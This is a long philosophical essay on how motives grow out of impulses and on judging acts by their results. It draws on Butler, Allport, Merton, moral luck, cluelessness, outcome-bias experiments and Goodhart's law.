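Butler's argument works well for hunger but not for everything pleasant. A walker may enjoy the scent of a hedge without having wanted to smell it. The argument also doesn't rule out wanting a pleasure after having had it once, as Ruth does when she comes back full from lunch. It does support the narrower conclusion that if Ruth's only desire were for the pleasure of satisfying her desires, she would have no other desire to satisfy and so could not get that pleasure.

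Some of Butler's contemporaries thought that everyone always acts from self-love, because the satisfaction of any desire belongs to the person who has it. Butler replied that people can use the word that way, but they will then need new words to distinguish a man who coolly works out his own advantage from one who ruins himself to take revenge or save a friend. The satisfaction of every desire, cruel or kind, belongs to the person who has it, so that fact cannot show which desire a person acted on. Butler was content to say that benevolence is no more disinterested than hatred.

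He also thought that people who care only about their own happiness are likely to miss it, because happiness consists in satisfying other desires. Adams's art lover at Chartres is a later example of this.

### How a blind impulse becomes a pursuit of satisfaction

Martineau, whose ranking of motives Sidgwick attacked in *The Methods of Ethics*, also had a theory of how motives develop that does not depend on the ranking. He was arguing against philosophers who held that only the idea of a pleasure can move anyone to act. On their view, a person has a pleasure, keeps an idea of it, and then acts to get it again. Martineau asked how the person first got the pleasure. People have to find food before they can enjoy eating it, so something must have sent them looking for it before they knew what it was like.

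Martineau's opponents could answer that a baby who thrashes about will find some pleasures by luck. Some early learning probably does happen this way. But such a baby already has an impulse to move, which Martineau counted as one of the basic impulses.

Martineau called the impulses that drive people towards something without any idea of the satisfaction it will bring *primary springs of action*. He listed twelve, including the appetites, fear, resentment, compassion and wonder. Each one brings its own kind of satisfaction when it reaches its object, and a person who has noticed this may begin to pursue the satisfaction itself. He called the resulting motives *secondary springs*. Hunger turns into a love of the pleasures of eating, and the urge to be active can turn into a love of power.

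It is strange that anyone should want to repeat an unpleasant impulse. Resentment feels bad, but venting it brings relief, and Martineau thought that people can develop a taste for the relief. His censorious man collects scandal about others and is disappointed when somebody proves it false. His vindictive man first got angry because someone insulted him, and now he looks for occasions to feel wronged. He has gone through the same steps as Ruth, with much worse results.

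In *Psychology: Briefer Course*, the American psychologist William James used the usual definition of instinct, which is acting in a way that produces certain ends without foreseeing them or having learned how. A hen sits on eggs because they seem to her the obvious thing to sit on, and she needs no idea of chicks. James thought people were much the same, since hardly anyone eats dinner in order to be nourished. A man who likes the taste takes another bite without asking why. He added that an animal with memory can come to foresee the result of an instinctive act after doing it once.

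But a hen that has already hatched a brood can hardly sit on her second nest as blindly as she sat on her first. James contrasted her with an insect that never sees its eggs hatch and so acts blindly every time it lays them. Repetition therefore gives an impulse a purpose only if the animal also experiences the result and connects it with what it did.

Memory can also end a practice. In James's examples, a rat that once escaped from a trap leaves the bait alone the next time. A boy sees a fat toad and smashes it with a stone, but something about the dying toad's clasped hands makes the act seem mean. When he meets another toad, he may protect it from his friends. Neither the rat nor the boy foresaw the experience that changed their behavior. Ruth didn't foresee her scolding either, and if her mother had been fiercer, it might have been the only thing Ruth remembered about the bakery.

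### Side effects that become new aims

Wilhelm Wundt, one of the founders of experimental psychology, named the process the *heterogony of ends* in *Outlines of Psychology* (1897). The term means roughly that aims arise from something other than themselves. He wrote that an act always has secondary effects that the agent did not think of when forming the aim. These effects then enter "new series of motives", where they alter the old aims or add new ones.

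Wundt's explanation comes from his general theory of the mind, which holds that when several mental processes combine, the product contains something that none of them contained separately. This new content relates to the old contents and changes how they relate to each other, so the next product is different again. When a customer admires Ruth's roll, for instance, Ruth has an experience that was not present in her hunger or in her liking for the baker. Because of it, she now sees bread as something she might be good at making as well as something to eat.

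Wundt's "always" is reasonable if it means that every act has some effects the agent did not think of, but not all of these effects become motives. Sparrows eat the crumbs that Ruth drops outside the shop, and this never gives her a reason to go back, because she doesn't notice. In his short statement of the law, Wundt does not say which side effects will become aims. James's hen and insect suggest part of the answer, which is that the agent must perceive the effect and remember it. She must also care about it, and that depends on the impulses she already has.

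### Motives that outlive their origin

Ruth's hunger has no part in what she does twenty years later. Gordon Allport's *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937) argues that it need not still be supplying the energy in some hidden way. *Functional autonomy* means that an adult motive keeps itself going and no longer depends on the motive it grew out of. The two are connected only historically, like a grown tree and its seed. Allport was opposing psychoanalysis and William McDougall, who derived every motive from a few inborn instincts. According to Allport, McDougall's theory traces a mother's care, an old man's philanthropy and a collector's passion for bric-a-brac to the same parental instinct.

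Allport began with familiar characters. A sailor who first went to sea to earn his food is now a rich banker and still longs for the sea. A good workman cannot bring himself to do sloppy work, even when being careful costs him money. A young mother who did not want her child looks after him because she fears the neighbours' criticism, and gradually comes to love him. When he grows up to be a criminal, the neighbours criticise her for indulging him, but she stands by him.

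The mother is the most persuasive of the three examples. Her original motive, to please the neighbours, has faded and would now lead her to give up on her son. The sailor is less persuasive, because he may have enjoyed the freedom and the company from his first voyage. In that case his love of the sea was one of several original motives and has outlasted his need for wages. All three are types that Allport expected his readers to recognise, not people he had studied.

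Allport cited experiments in which rats that had learned a habit when hungry often kept performing it after they had eaten all they wanted. He also cited an experiment by Willard Olson, who put collodion, a solution that dries to a film, on rats' ears twice, four days apart, which made them scratch and clean their ears. A month after the experiment began, Olson found no irritation under a microscope, but the rats were still making a very large number of cleaning movements. This shows that a habit can outlast its cause by some weeks, but not that the habit had become a motive or that it wouldn't have slowly died out. Allport acknowledged that the experiment left open whether the habit was permanent.

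Behaviourists argued instead that the old habit responds to cues nobody has noticed. An angler who always fished in fine June weather may, while in the city, feel like fishing when the temperature is right. Allport thought this explanation left too much to chance, because people with a strong interest look for things connected with it. An angler who spends January reading about trout is doing this. Still, hidden cues are hard to rule out in any single case, because an old habit has usually picked up many of them.

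McDougall's sharper objection was that if practised skills turn into motives, the most practised skills should be the strongest motives, yet nobody has a strong desire to get dressed for its own sake. Allport answered that a skill motivates people only until they master it. A child learning to walk will walk for the sake of it, and someone learning to drive is eager to master driving, but both lose interest once the skill becomes automatic. Art, science and craftsmanship remain interests because nobody ever fully masters them.

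This explains Ruth rather well, since she can always make a better loaf. It does not fit Allport's rats. They had nothing left to learn about cleaning their ears, so if incompleteness keeps a motive alive, their scratching is some other kind of persistence. His theory seems to cover at least two things, habits that continue for a while by themselves and interests that people actively pursue, and the evidence for the habits gives little support to the claim about interests.

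### Acting with gratification and acting for it

Being gratified by an act does not show that someone did it for the gratification. Ruth could not have been seeking praise on her first visit to the bakery, because she had no idea that there would be any. An observer who saw only how pleased she was afterwards might easily have thought that she went for the praise. People make the same inference about kindness when they say that a volunteer "gets something out of it", as though that settled why he volunteers. Researchers face a similar problem when they ask whether an AI system trained with rewards has come to seek them.

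The inference is stronger after many repetitions, when the agent knows what she will feel, but she can still expect a pleasure without acting for it. Suppose Ruth sends a loaf every Friday to a housebound old man and is always pleased to hear that he has eaten it. Now suppose she has to choose. Either he gets the bread and she never hears about it, or he goes without and she receives a convincing report that he ate. If she wanted only the pleasure, she would choose the false report. If she chooses to feed him, her pleasure depends on a wish for something other than pleasure, which is how Butler described hunger.

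The test has limits. Ruth might choose to feed the man because the thought of preferring a lie makes her uncomfortable, and then her own feelings would still be part of her motive. She might also want both things. Butler also noticed that love of one's neighbour can gratify in two ways. It is satisfied as a natural affection only when the other person benefits, but the knowledge of having tried is enough to satisfy it as a virtuous principle. So if the loaf goes astray, the kind woman may be disappointed about the old man and still take some satisfaction in having sent it.

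A practice can also begin from one motive and continue from another, and then a single verdict on "the motive" may have no clear meaning. The mother in Allport's example raises her child out of fear of the neighbours in the first months and out of love in later years. Neither motive alone explains the whole period, and an average of the two would not describe her at any point in it.

Asking about particular acts reduces the difficulty but doesn't remove it. The mother may have got up on one particular night purely out of love, and a court or a friend will often want to know about a single act. But people also judge practices, careers and institutions, which have no single moment of decision. Even a single act can have one motive for starting and another for the way it goes on. Ruth may light her oven on a Monday because she needs the money, and then spend ten extra minutes on a loaf because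 she can't bear to sell a bad one.

Which motives an evaluator should examine depends on what she wants to know. If she is deciding how much credit a man deserves for founding a hospital, she should ask what moved him when he founded it. But his motives matter much less than those of the people who run the hospital now if she wants to know whether it will still treat poor patients when they become unprofitable. Kant's shopkeeper may have started charging fair prices to keep his customers and, after thirty years, come to find cheating disgusting. The owner who is thinking of sending him to the remote road needs to know how he feels about cheating now.

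Allport gave similar examples of people who become what they once pretended to be, such as a professional hostess who comes to enjoy the smiling role that used to annoy her. Ross thought we cannot choose our motives on the spot and can only cultivate them over time. If Allport is right, one way to cultivate a motive is to keep doing what someone with that motive would do, though presumably many people who try this never acquire it.

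### Dewey's reply

The American philosopher John Dewey thought it was a mistake to contrast motives with consequences. In an early textbook, *Outlines of a Critical Theory of Ethics* (1891), he defined a motive as the end the agent has in view, which makes foreseen consequences part of the motive. If a child says he hit his playmate because he was angry, he has named the feeling that pushed him but not his motive, which might have been to get even. Dewey held that consequences nobody could foresee have no more to do with the morality of an act than the turning of the earth does. He saw character and conduct as the inner and outer sides of the same thing.

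Dewey's definition makes motive and foreseen consequence agree, but it leaves out much of what happens to Ruth. If she follows a smell without any idea of what she will do when she reaches it, then by this definition she has no motive and her act is not yet conduct. Her later motives come from the unforeseen effects that Dewey set aside as morally irrelevant.

Dewey's later account, in *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), handles this better. It treats all conduct as an interaction between human nature and its surroundings. Dewey complained about people so concerned with the purity of their motives that they become inhuman, and about practical people who respond by caring only for success. He held that a person's character is a set of habits, and that we know a habit by the effects it regularly produces. One act is too small a sample, because accidents can spoil or improve its results. Over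 many acts, the accidents tend to cancel out and the tendency of the character becomes visible.

On Dewey's view, someone who judges motives is also judging consequences, but considers a long series of them rather than just one. We think well of the kind neighbour whose soup put her friend in hospital because her disposition usually helps people. Bentham and Hume had both valued motives partly for their usual effects, but Dewey made those effects part of what it is to have a certain character.

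The reply works best for habits a person has had many chances to show, and helps much less with a first or rare act. A man may have only one chance in his life to betray a friend for a fortune, so there is no series of such occasions to average. We could look at his other acts, but we would have to decide which ones resemble this one. Whether a long record of honest sales counts depends, as with Kant's shopkeeper, on why he was honest. So we need some idea of his motive before we can tell which of his past effects to count.

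Dewey could reasonably say that the man's character includes what he *would* do in circumstances that have never come up. But a running account of effects cannot include one that has not happened yet, and two men with identical records might act differently when the fortune is at stake.

### Effects on other people

Many effects never come back to the agent in a form that she can learn from. Ruth's success may put a baker in the next village out of business without her ever hearing about it. The sociologist Robert K. Merton, in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), asked why people fail to foresee such things, and he gave five sources:

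1. *Ignorance.* People do not know enough to predict the result. Often it would be foolish to find out more, because the time is worth more spent on something else.
2. *Error.* They have misjudged the situation, for example by assuming that what worked before will work again.
3. *Immediate interest.* They want one result so badly that they do not consider what else the act will do. Merton called this the "imperious immediacy of interest".
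4. *Basic values.* They believe that an act is required of them and so do not ask about its further results. Merton's example was the Protestant ethic, in which religious discipline and hard work produced wealth, and the wealth then weakened the discipline.
5. *Public prediction.* A forecast changes the behaviour it describes. Marx predicted that workers would grow steadily poorer, and Merton suggested that socialist preaching helped them to organise, which slowed the process down.

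Immediate interest is the closest of these to impulse. A hungry person may know that the last loaf was meant for somebody else and not think about it until afterwards. She is not ignorant in the ordinary sense, so more information would not help much. Merton also warned against inferring an aim from a result, since people like to claim they meant whatever happened. He gave the example of a rider who is thrown from his horse and says he was simply dismounting.

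Merton pointed out that unforeseen consequences need not be unwelcome. Bernard Mandeville, a Dutch doctor living in London, had already made the scandalous argument that vices can have welcome ones in *The Fable of the Bees: Private Vices, Publick Benefits* (1714). His hive is full of vain, greedy and dishonest bees, whose taste for luxury gives work to millions of the poor. When the bees become honest, trade collapses and most of the hive loses its living. The story is more convincing as satire than as economics, because honest bees who no longer needed locks could have paid the locksmiths to make something else. Mandeville added that vices become benefits only when a skilful politician manages them.

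Adam Smith disliked Mandeville's book. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), he objected that Mandeville had produced his paradox by treating every passion as wholly vicious, whatever its degree or direction. If even wearing a clean shirt counts as a vice, it is easy to show that vice supports trades such as laundry. Smith kept the mechanism, though, and applied it to ordinary self-interest in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). A merchant keeps his money in domestic trade because he feels it is safer there, and invests it where it will earn the most. This adds to the income of the whole country, so he promotes "an end which was no part of his intention".

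Smith claimed only that this happens frequently. Much depends on whether the merchant has competitors. If he does, he can gain by selling better goods for less, which benefits his customers even though he did not aim to benefit them. Smith also remarked that people in the same trade seldom meet, even for amusement, without the conversation ending in some scheme to raise prices. Merchants who carry out such a scheme are seeking their own gain, just as they do when they compete, but this time it harms their customers.

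## Judging results that depend on luck

Whether Smith's merchant helps or harms his customers depends a good deal on whether he has competitors, which an observer can find out. But often only luck separates a good result from a bad one. A man who leaves a ladder against a garden wall may come back an hour later to find it untouched, or to find that a child has fallen from it and broken an arm.

Someone who judges him by effects has to say which effects count. She might count only those that occurred, so that he did wrong only if a child fell. She might count those a reasonable person in his place would have foreseen. Or she might multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability given the man's own evidence, then add the products to get the act's *expected value*. A possible broken arm then counts against him in proportion to its probability, even if nobody climbs the ladder.

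Foreseeable and expected effects usually support the same verdict, but they can differ when the agent has missed something. Suppose a notice on the gate announced a school visit and the man walked past without reading it. On the evidence he had, the risk was tiny, but a reasonable person would have read the notice and moved the ladder.

### Three drugs

*Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (Jackson, 1991) defended judging acts by their probable results. Its example of three drugs has become a standard way of distinguishing expected value from actual results. Jill, a doctor, is treating John for a skin complaint that is unpleasant but not dangerous. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure John completely and the other will kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which.

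Let a complete cure be worth 10, partial relief 8 and death −1,000. (These numbers are invented.) Jill should think each of the two possibilities equally likely, so the choice looks like this:

| | If B cures and C kills | If C cures and B kills | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Drug B | 10 | −1,000 | −495 |
| Drug C | −1,000 | 10 | −495 |

Jill should obviously prescribe A. Yet she knows beforehand that A will not have the best result, because one of the other drugs would give John 2 units more. A would still be the right choice if the wrong drug only left John much itchier than A would, with a result worth, say, 5. If the wrong drug's result is worth *d*, then B and C each have an expected value of 5 + *d*/2, which is less than 8 whenever *d* is less than 6.

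Someone who judges by actual results can say without contradiction that the best act was to prescribe whichever drug would have cured the patient, and that nobody should blame Jill for failing to do it. But this doesn't help Jill, who would have to guess between B and C to aim for the best actual result. It is also a poor way to judge doctors. A colleague who prescribes B and is lucky scores 10 to Jill's 8, so a hospital that compared them on one patient each would prefer the colleague.

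Judging an action by its foreseeable effects requires weighing them against each other. A reasonable doctor foresees that B might cure John and that it might kill him, and she has to decide whether the chance of a cure justifies the risk of death.

Expected value has its own weakness, since it depends on the evidence the agent happens to have. Suppose a test result in Jill's drawer shows that B is the cure, and she has not bothered to look. A is still the best choice on her evidence, but she has done something wrong. We can identify her mistake by judging her earlier decision not to look in the drawer. Looking would have taken a minute and allowed her to give John a result worth 10 instead of 8.

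Jackson used this way of judging to explain why a person who cares about everyone's good may still spend most of his effort on friends and family. People can predict how their acts will affect friends and family better than they can predict the effects on strangers. This justifies some favouritism, but only when the extra knowledge matters more than the difference in need. Even if a father can predict exactly how much his daughter will enjoy a second pony, spending the money on a hospital could still do more expected good.

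### Two drunk drivers

Kneer and Machery, in *No luck for moral luck*, describe two people who drive home after drinking the same amount. A child stumbles in front of Sally's car, and she runs over and kills the child. John gets home without incident.

Many philosophers have thought that people blame Sally more than John, and that people also accept what Kneer and Machery call the control principle, which is that we are morally responsible only for the features of our actions that we control. Neither driver controlled whether a child would be in the road, so if the control principle is true, Sally cannot be more to blame than John.

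According to *The Problem of Moral Luck*, philosophers did not widely appreciate this puzzle until Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams published papers on it in 1976. Nagel defined luck as a lack of control. Moral luck, in his sense, occurs when a significant part of what someone does depends on things beyond his control and we still judge him for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* calls luck in how things turn out *resultant luck*, and lists three other kinds that Nagel identified, which concern a person's circumstances, his character and the earlier causes of what he does.

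Williams's main example was a painter loosely based on Gauguin, who leaves his family to pursue his art without knowing whether he will be any good. Williams thought that only success could justify the choice, so the painter has to wait to find out whether he was justified. This case is harder than the drivers for people who think we should be judged only on what we control, because nobody would say that the painter should have been more careful. But his success would justify him mainly to himself and to people who like the paintings. Even if his wife and children admired the paintings, they could still say that he wronged them.

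Luck seems to make much less difference to blame when nobody was at fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two drivers who take every precaution, one of whom kills a dog that runs into the road. We might expect that driver to feel worse than the other, but most of us would not think he deserved to be judged more harshly.

One reply to the puzzle is that an accident changes what we know about the driver. Suppose that drunk drivers come in two equally common kinds, with the worse kind hitting someone on one trip in 100 and the better kind on one trip in 1,000. If all we know is that a drunk driver hit someone, there is a 91% chance that he is of the worse kind. If all we know is that he got home safely, the chance is 49.8%, almost unchanged from 50%. So it is reasonable to think worse of a drunk driver who has an accident if we know nothing else about him. But in the philosophers'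 example we already know that Sally and John were equally careless, so the reply doesn't justify blaming Sally more. It does explain why we might feel like doing so, since this inference is useful with strangers and we may keep making it out of habit.

Another reply is that the accident changes what Sally owes. She must answer to the child's parents and may owe them compensation, which John owes nobody. It doesn't follow that she drove worse than he did. Similarly, if two people play football next to a greenhouse and one breaks a pane, only that person has to pay for it.

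This seems the best account of the drivers, but it does not fully explain how we treat Sally. Besides having to pay more, she would face more anger from many people and probably a longer prison sentence, which does not compensate the parents. Anyone who thinks the drivers are equally at fault has to say either that the extra anger is a mistake or that it expresses something other than a judgment about fault, such as grief.

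It is also hard to say where to stop discounting luck. Sally did not choose her temperament, or the friend who invited her to a bar with no bus home. If people are responsible only for what is free of luck, they may not be responsible for anything. It is safer to claim only that luck *after* a decision does not change the fault in the decision. Sally's temperament, unlike the child in the road, helped determine what she decided to do. This principle does not cover luck before the decision, and someone who finds that luck unfair will want a better reason for drawing the line there. Levy (2019), in *Putting the Luck Back Into Moral Luck*, points out that even one person's intuitions are never entirely consistent, so any account of moral luck will have to give some of them up. We lose fairly little by giving up the intuition that Sally was more at fault, as long as we can still say that she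 owes more.

### Effects that nobody can foresee

People notice the child's death, but most effects of an act go unnoticed. Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, explains why these may still be larger than the effects we see. She imagines someone helping an old lady across the road. This delays them both by a few seconds, and they then slightly delay other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A delay of seconds almost certainly changes which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born. Everything that child does, and everything that follows from it, is partly a result of helping the old lady.

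These effects don't die away, because the number of people affected grows with each generation. We also can't rely on the good effects to cancel the bad ones. Suppose someone tosses a coin repeatedly and takes a step right for heads and left for tails. She will take roughly equal numbers of steps each way, but her typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of tosses, from about 10 steps after 100 tosses to about 100 steps after 10,000.

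We can write the total difference in value between helping and not helping as *D* + *U*, where *D* comes from the effects we can foresee and *U* from all the others. If *D* is 1 and *U* follows a bell curve centered on zero, with a typical size of 100, then the chance that helping has the better results overall is only about 50.4%. Greaves accepts the conclusion that we can never be much more than 50% confident that one act will actually turn out better than another.

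People who say they judge an act by its results are judging it by the small part of those results they have noticed. Hajek, in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, thinks that judging by actual consequences has an even more serious problem, because it relies on dubious assumptions about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Greaves sets this kind of problem aside by assuming determinism, so that each possible act would lead to one definite future.

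Expected value does better here. Helping the old lady might lead to the birth of a dictator in the next century, but not helping her might too, and we have no more reason to expect one than the other. If we give the two possibilities equal probability, they cancel out, so the average of *U* is zero and the expected value of helping is higher by exactly *D*.

James Lenman, whose *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) had pressed the problem, objected to this step. The step relies on a *principle of indifference*, which says that we should give possibilities equal probability when we have no more evidence for one than for another. Stated without restrictions, the principle contradicts itself. Suppose I am about to take a book from a shelf and you know only that its cover is a single colour. The principle gives red a probability of 1/2 if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but much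 less if they are red, blue, green and so on.

Greaves replies that the principle must be sound in some restricted form, even though nobody has worked out what the restrictions are. We use it for a coin we know nothing about, and she argues that medical statistics depends on something like it too. Her reply seems right in the case of the old lady, because the two stories about the dictator mirror each other. The choice between helping and not helping isn't arbitrary in the way the choice of colours for the book is.

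Greaves calls such cases *simple*. A case is *complex* when we have specific reasons to think that each act's unforeseen effects will be better than the other's, and no clear way to weigh those reasons. Her example is a charity that gives out bed nets to prevent malaria. Charity evaluators mostly count the deaths of young children that it prevents. But saving children also changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. These arguments are not symmetrical, so we cannot assume that they cancel out.

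Suppose the nets do 10 units of direct good and their effect on population is worth either 30 or −30. If *p* is the probability that the effect is bad, the nets have an expected value of 40 − 60*p*, which is positive when *p* is below 2/3. Someone who is sure *p* is 0.4 can give the money with a clear conscience, but someone who thinks the evidence allows anything from 0.3 to 0.8 gets an expected value between 22 and −8.

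Greaves tentatively suggests that it may then be indeterminate whether giving the money is permissible. She prefers this to saying that either choice is fine, which would make the donor's choice like one between two equally good apples, something people don't agonise over. But she also notes that choosing a degree or a job often has the same structure, and most people do it without much anguish. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes.

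A charity evaluator can reasonably count only the children saved, since those are the effects she can measure. In a simple case, leaving out the other effects does not change the expected value. In a complex case, she is assuming that the other effects will not reverse her verdict, and she cannot tell from the number of children saved whether that assumption is likely to be right.

### Rating a decision after seeing the result

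Most people who judge a decision, such as an operation or an investment, already know its near-term result. The question is whether they can ignore that result when they should.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, point out that a result can be fair evidence about what the decision-maker knew, if the judge doesn't already know it. People can also learn about the odds in similar decisions from a result, much as you learn something about an unfamiliar deck by drawing a red card, but nothing new about an ordinary full deck. To show that people give results too much weight, an experimenter therefore has to tell them everything relevant that the decision-maker knew.

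In their first experiment, Baron and Hershey asked 20 undergraduates to rate the quality of the thinking behind 15 medical decisions, from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. When his doctor decided to operate and the man lived, the students rated the decision 0.85 on average. When he died, they rated it −0.05. Across all the matched pairs of cases, successful decisions scored 0.70 higher.

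The students might have suspected that a doctor knows more than a short description contains. The third experiment made this much less plausible by using gambles. A man could choose $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300, and the 40 participants knew that a fair roulette wheel decided the result. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated his decision to gamble 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Their ratings also depended on what he had missed if he chose the $200. They rated that choice 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won.

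Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students in the first experiment whether results should affect their ratings. Seven said no and one was unsure, but those seven had still rated the successful decisions higher. Four of the eight said they had ignored the results, but all four had favoured the successful decisions.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people recruited online. Each person read only one version, so nobody could repeat a remembered rating, as many students in the original study said they had done. Participants rated the doctor's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a large gap of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient made the decision himself, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90.

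But most of these participants thought that results were relevant. When asked whether they should take the outcome into account, they gave average answers above 4 in every condition, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). Only 44 people said that they should not, and they too rated the success higher than the failure, at 1.71 against 0.96. The others may have thought that "evaluate the decision" included how it turned out. They also answered this question after giving their rating, so some of them may have been defending the rating.

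The 44 people, like the original seven students, were biased by their own standards, because they broke a rule they accepted. Calling the other participants biased assumes that Baron and Hershey's rule is correct, which the experiment cannot show. The argument for the rule is that once we know everything the decision-maker knew, the result adds nothing to our judgment of the decision. If a surgeon knows that the risk of death is 8%, we learn nothing from a patient's death about how well he thought. This is a good argument, but it doesn't depend on how the participants responded.

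### Wrongness, blame and punishment

People may also weigh results differently depending on what they are asked. Fiery Cushman's *Crime and punishment* (2008) argued that people judge whether an act was wrong mainly by what the agent believed and wanted, but also consider the harm she caused when deciding how much to punish her. Kneer and Machery report that Cushman found the outcome strongly affected judgments of blame and punishment, but only marginally affected judgments of wrongness and permissibility.

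Kneer and Machery then tested whether the effect of luck survives a direct comparison. They wrote about two mothers who each leave a two-year-old standing beside a bath for five minutes to answer the phone. Anna returns to find her son drowned, while Beth finds hers still standing where she left him. In the first study, 196 Americans recruited online each read one of the two stories. Those who read about Anna gave her much higher ratings for deserved punishment than the others gave Beth (by 0.79 standard deviations), and somewhat higher ratings for wrongness (0.44) and blame (0.39).

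Another 95 people read both stories, and most gave the two mothers exactly the same ratings. When 320 people compared two toymakers who used paint without testing it for lead, most again gave both exactly the same ratings, even though one toymaker's puppets killed three children and the other's did no harm.

| Judged the lucky and unlucky agent identically | Mothers | Toymakers |
|---|---|---|
| How wrong | 89% | 89% |
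| How blameworthy | 87% | 83% |
| How impermissible | 96% | 90% |
| How much punishment | 64% | 55% |

So judgments of blame resembled judgments of wrongness here, whereas Cushman had found that they resembled judgments about punishment. The wording of the questions may explain the difference. Cushman told Kneer and Machery that he had asked about "blame", whereas they asked how "blameworthy" the agent was.

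To find the cause of the difference, Kneer and Machery had 566 people each read one story about the mothers. People thought that Anna and Beth had known and believed much the same things. But they put the chance of an accident at 59% on average if the boy had drowned and 47% if he had not, and they agreed more strongly that Anna should have seen the danger. Kneer and Machery attribute this to *hindsight bias*, the tendency to think that something had been more likely once we know it happened. In their view, people who blame Anna more misjudge the probability of an accident, and they stop doing so when they see both cases.

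This may be too hard on the participants. They weren't told how dangerous it is to leave a toddler by a bath, so someone who wasn't sure could reasonably treat a drowning as some evidence that it is very dangerous. Baron and Hershey's participants didn't have this excuse, because they knew the odds. The comparison of the two mothers is more convincing than the probability estimates, because anyone who reads both stories can see that the women took the same risk.

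But comparing two stories that differ in one respect makes it fairly obvious what the experimenter is interested in, and some people may give matching answers to look consistent. Kneer and Machery also say that ordinary moral and legal judgments are usually about one case at a time.

The result matters to the puzzle about luck because the puzzle depended on a claim about what people think, although everybody could agree that the mothers were equally at fault and still be wrong. Williams said that moral luck "cannot leave the concept of morality where it was". If only about one person in ten thinks on reflection that Anna acted more wrongly, there is less reason to change the concept. Kneer and Machery don't think the remaining disagreement about punishment is very puzzling, because deserved punishment may depend on things besides fault, such as deterrence. They acknowledge that the research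 has mostly studied Westerners, and people elsewhere may judge differently.

### When a side effect counts as intentional

These experiments kept the agent's state of mind the same and changed the result. Joshua Knobe's *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003) found that the result can also change what people say about the agent's state of mind. In one version of his story, the chairman of a company hears that a new programme will increase profits and harm the environment. He says he doesn't care about the environment and only wants the profits. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. The other version is the same except that the programme *helps* the environment.

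Most people who read the first version said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while most who read the second said he did not help it intentionally. Yet in both versions he foresaw the effect but was not aiming at it, and he would have counted the programme as a success without it. Sidgwick wanted to treat every foreseen effect as intended, but Knobe's readers seem to do so only when the effect is bad.

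If people call a side effect intentional partly because they disapprove of it, then it is partly circular to establish what an agent intended and use the answer to decide whether he acted wrongly. A jury deciding whether an employer intentionally exposed his workers to dust could let its disapproval influence its finding without noticing.

There are two reasons not to conclude that people are confused. First, they may say that the chairman harmed the environment *intentionally* without thinking that he *intended* to harm it, since "intentionally" can mean just that he knew about the harm and accepted it. Second, his indifference does not mean the same thing in both versions. When he is told of a harm, he ignores a reason to stop, but when he is told of a benefit, he ignores only an extra reason to do what he already planned. The doctrine of double effect relies on the narrower notion of what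 someone aims at, which Knobe's question was not about.

### Punishing accidents

There is a case for letting results affect punishment even if they do not affect fault, and Baron and Hershey make part of it themselves. It is usually hard to find out what someone knew, and serious harm is a clue that he was negligent. People also have a reason to lie about what they knew, but an injury such as a broken arm is difficult to hide. Even when a judge knows the person's state of mind, a general rule of punishing worse results more severely may set a clearer precedent for others.

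Another argument is that punishing accidents teaches people to take care. Someone who has to pay for whatever she breaks will learn to carry things more carefully, even if no one can prove she was careless. A child whose parents make her pay for what she breaks might learn faster than she would from a lecture about risk.

In *Accidental outcomes guide punishment in a "trembling hand" game* (2009), Cushman, Dreber and colleagues studied how people respond to accidents. One player divides ten dollars with another by choosing one of three dice and rolling it. One die usually gives a selfish division, another an equal one and the third a generous one, but any of them can produce any result. The other player sees the choice and the roll, and can then add to the first player's money or take some away. The choice of die shows fairly well what the first player was trying to do, but the responses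 still depended substantially on how the die landed.

This fits the idea that punishment for accidents is a way of teaching, but it also fits simple annoyance at losing money. We also can't tell from a punishment in one round whether the player would behave better in the next. Even what she should learn is unclear. If she chose the fair die and it landed on the selfish division, she could avoid another punishment by choosing the generous die next time, but she had already tried to be fair.

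The argument from teaching works only if the person could have made the harm less likely by taking precautions that were worth taking. Parents can easily stay with a toddler in the bathroom. But about 8 in 100 bypass patients will die even if the surgeon operates well, and if his hospital punishes him for each death, he may learn to turn away people whom the operation would probably help. Punishing only the accidents also teaches nothing useful to people who were lucky. John may drive home drunk a hundred times before he hits anyone, and each safe trip gives him a little more reason to think he can drive safely when drunk.

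## What goes wrong when a measured effect stands in for the goal

John can mistake luck for skill because he judges his driving by how his trips turn out. A hospital can make the same mistake if it promotes whichever of its 100 surgeons had the highest patient survival rate last year. She is probably better than average, but she was probably also lucky with her patients. When her survival rate falls the following year, the managers may suspect that she has stopped trying.

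The hospital wants good surgery and uses survival as a proxy for it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways a proxy can diverge from a goal once someone relies on it: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The four often occur together, but only some require someone to aim at the measure.

### Picking the best score

A *regressional* failure happens because selecting for a high score also selects for any difference between the score and the goal. This can happen even if the surgeons don't know that the hospital is counting. It would also happen if the hospital added a dice roll to each surgeon's true ability and promoted the surgeon with the highest total.

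To work out how large the effect is, let *V* be a surgeon's ability, *e* her luck, and *U* = *V* + *e* the score the hospital sees. Assume that ability and luck are independent and normally distributed (a bell curve), each with mean zero. We want to know what ability to expect from a surgeon who scored *u*.

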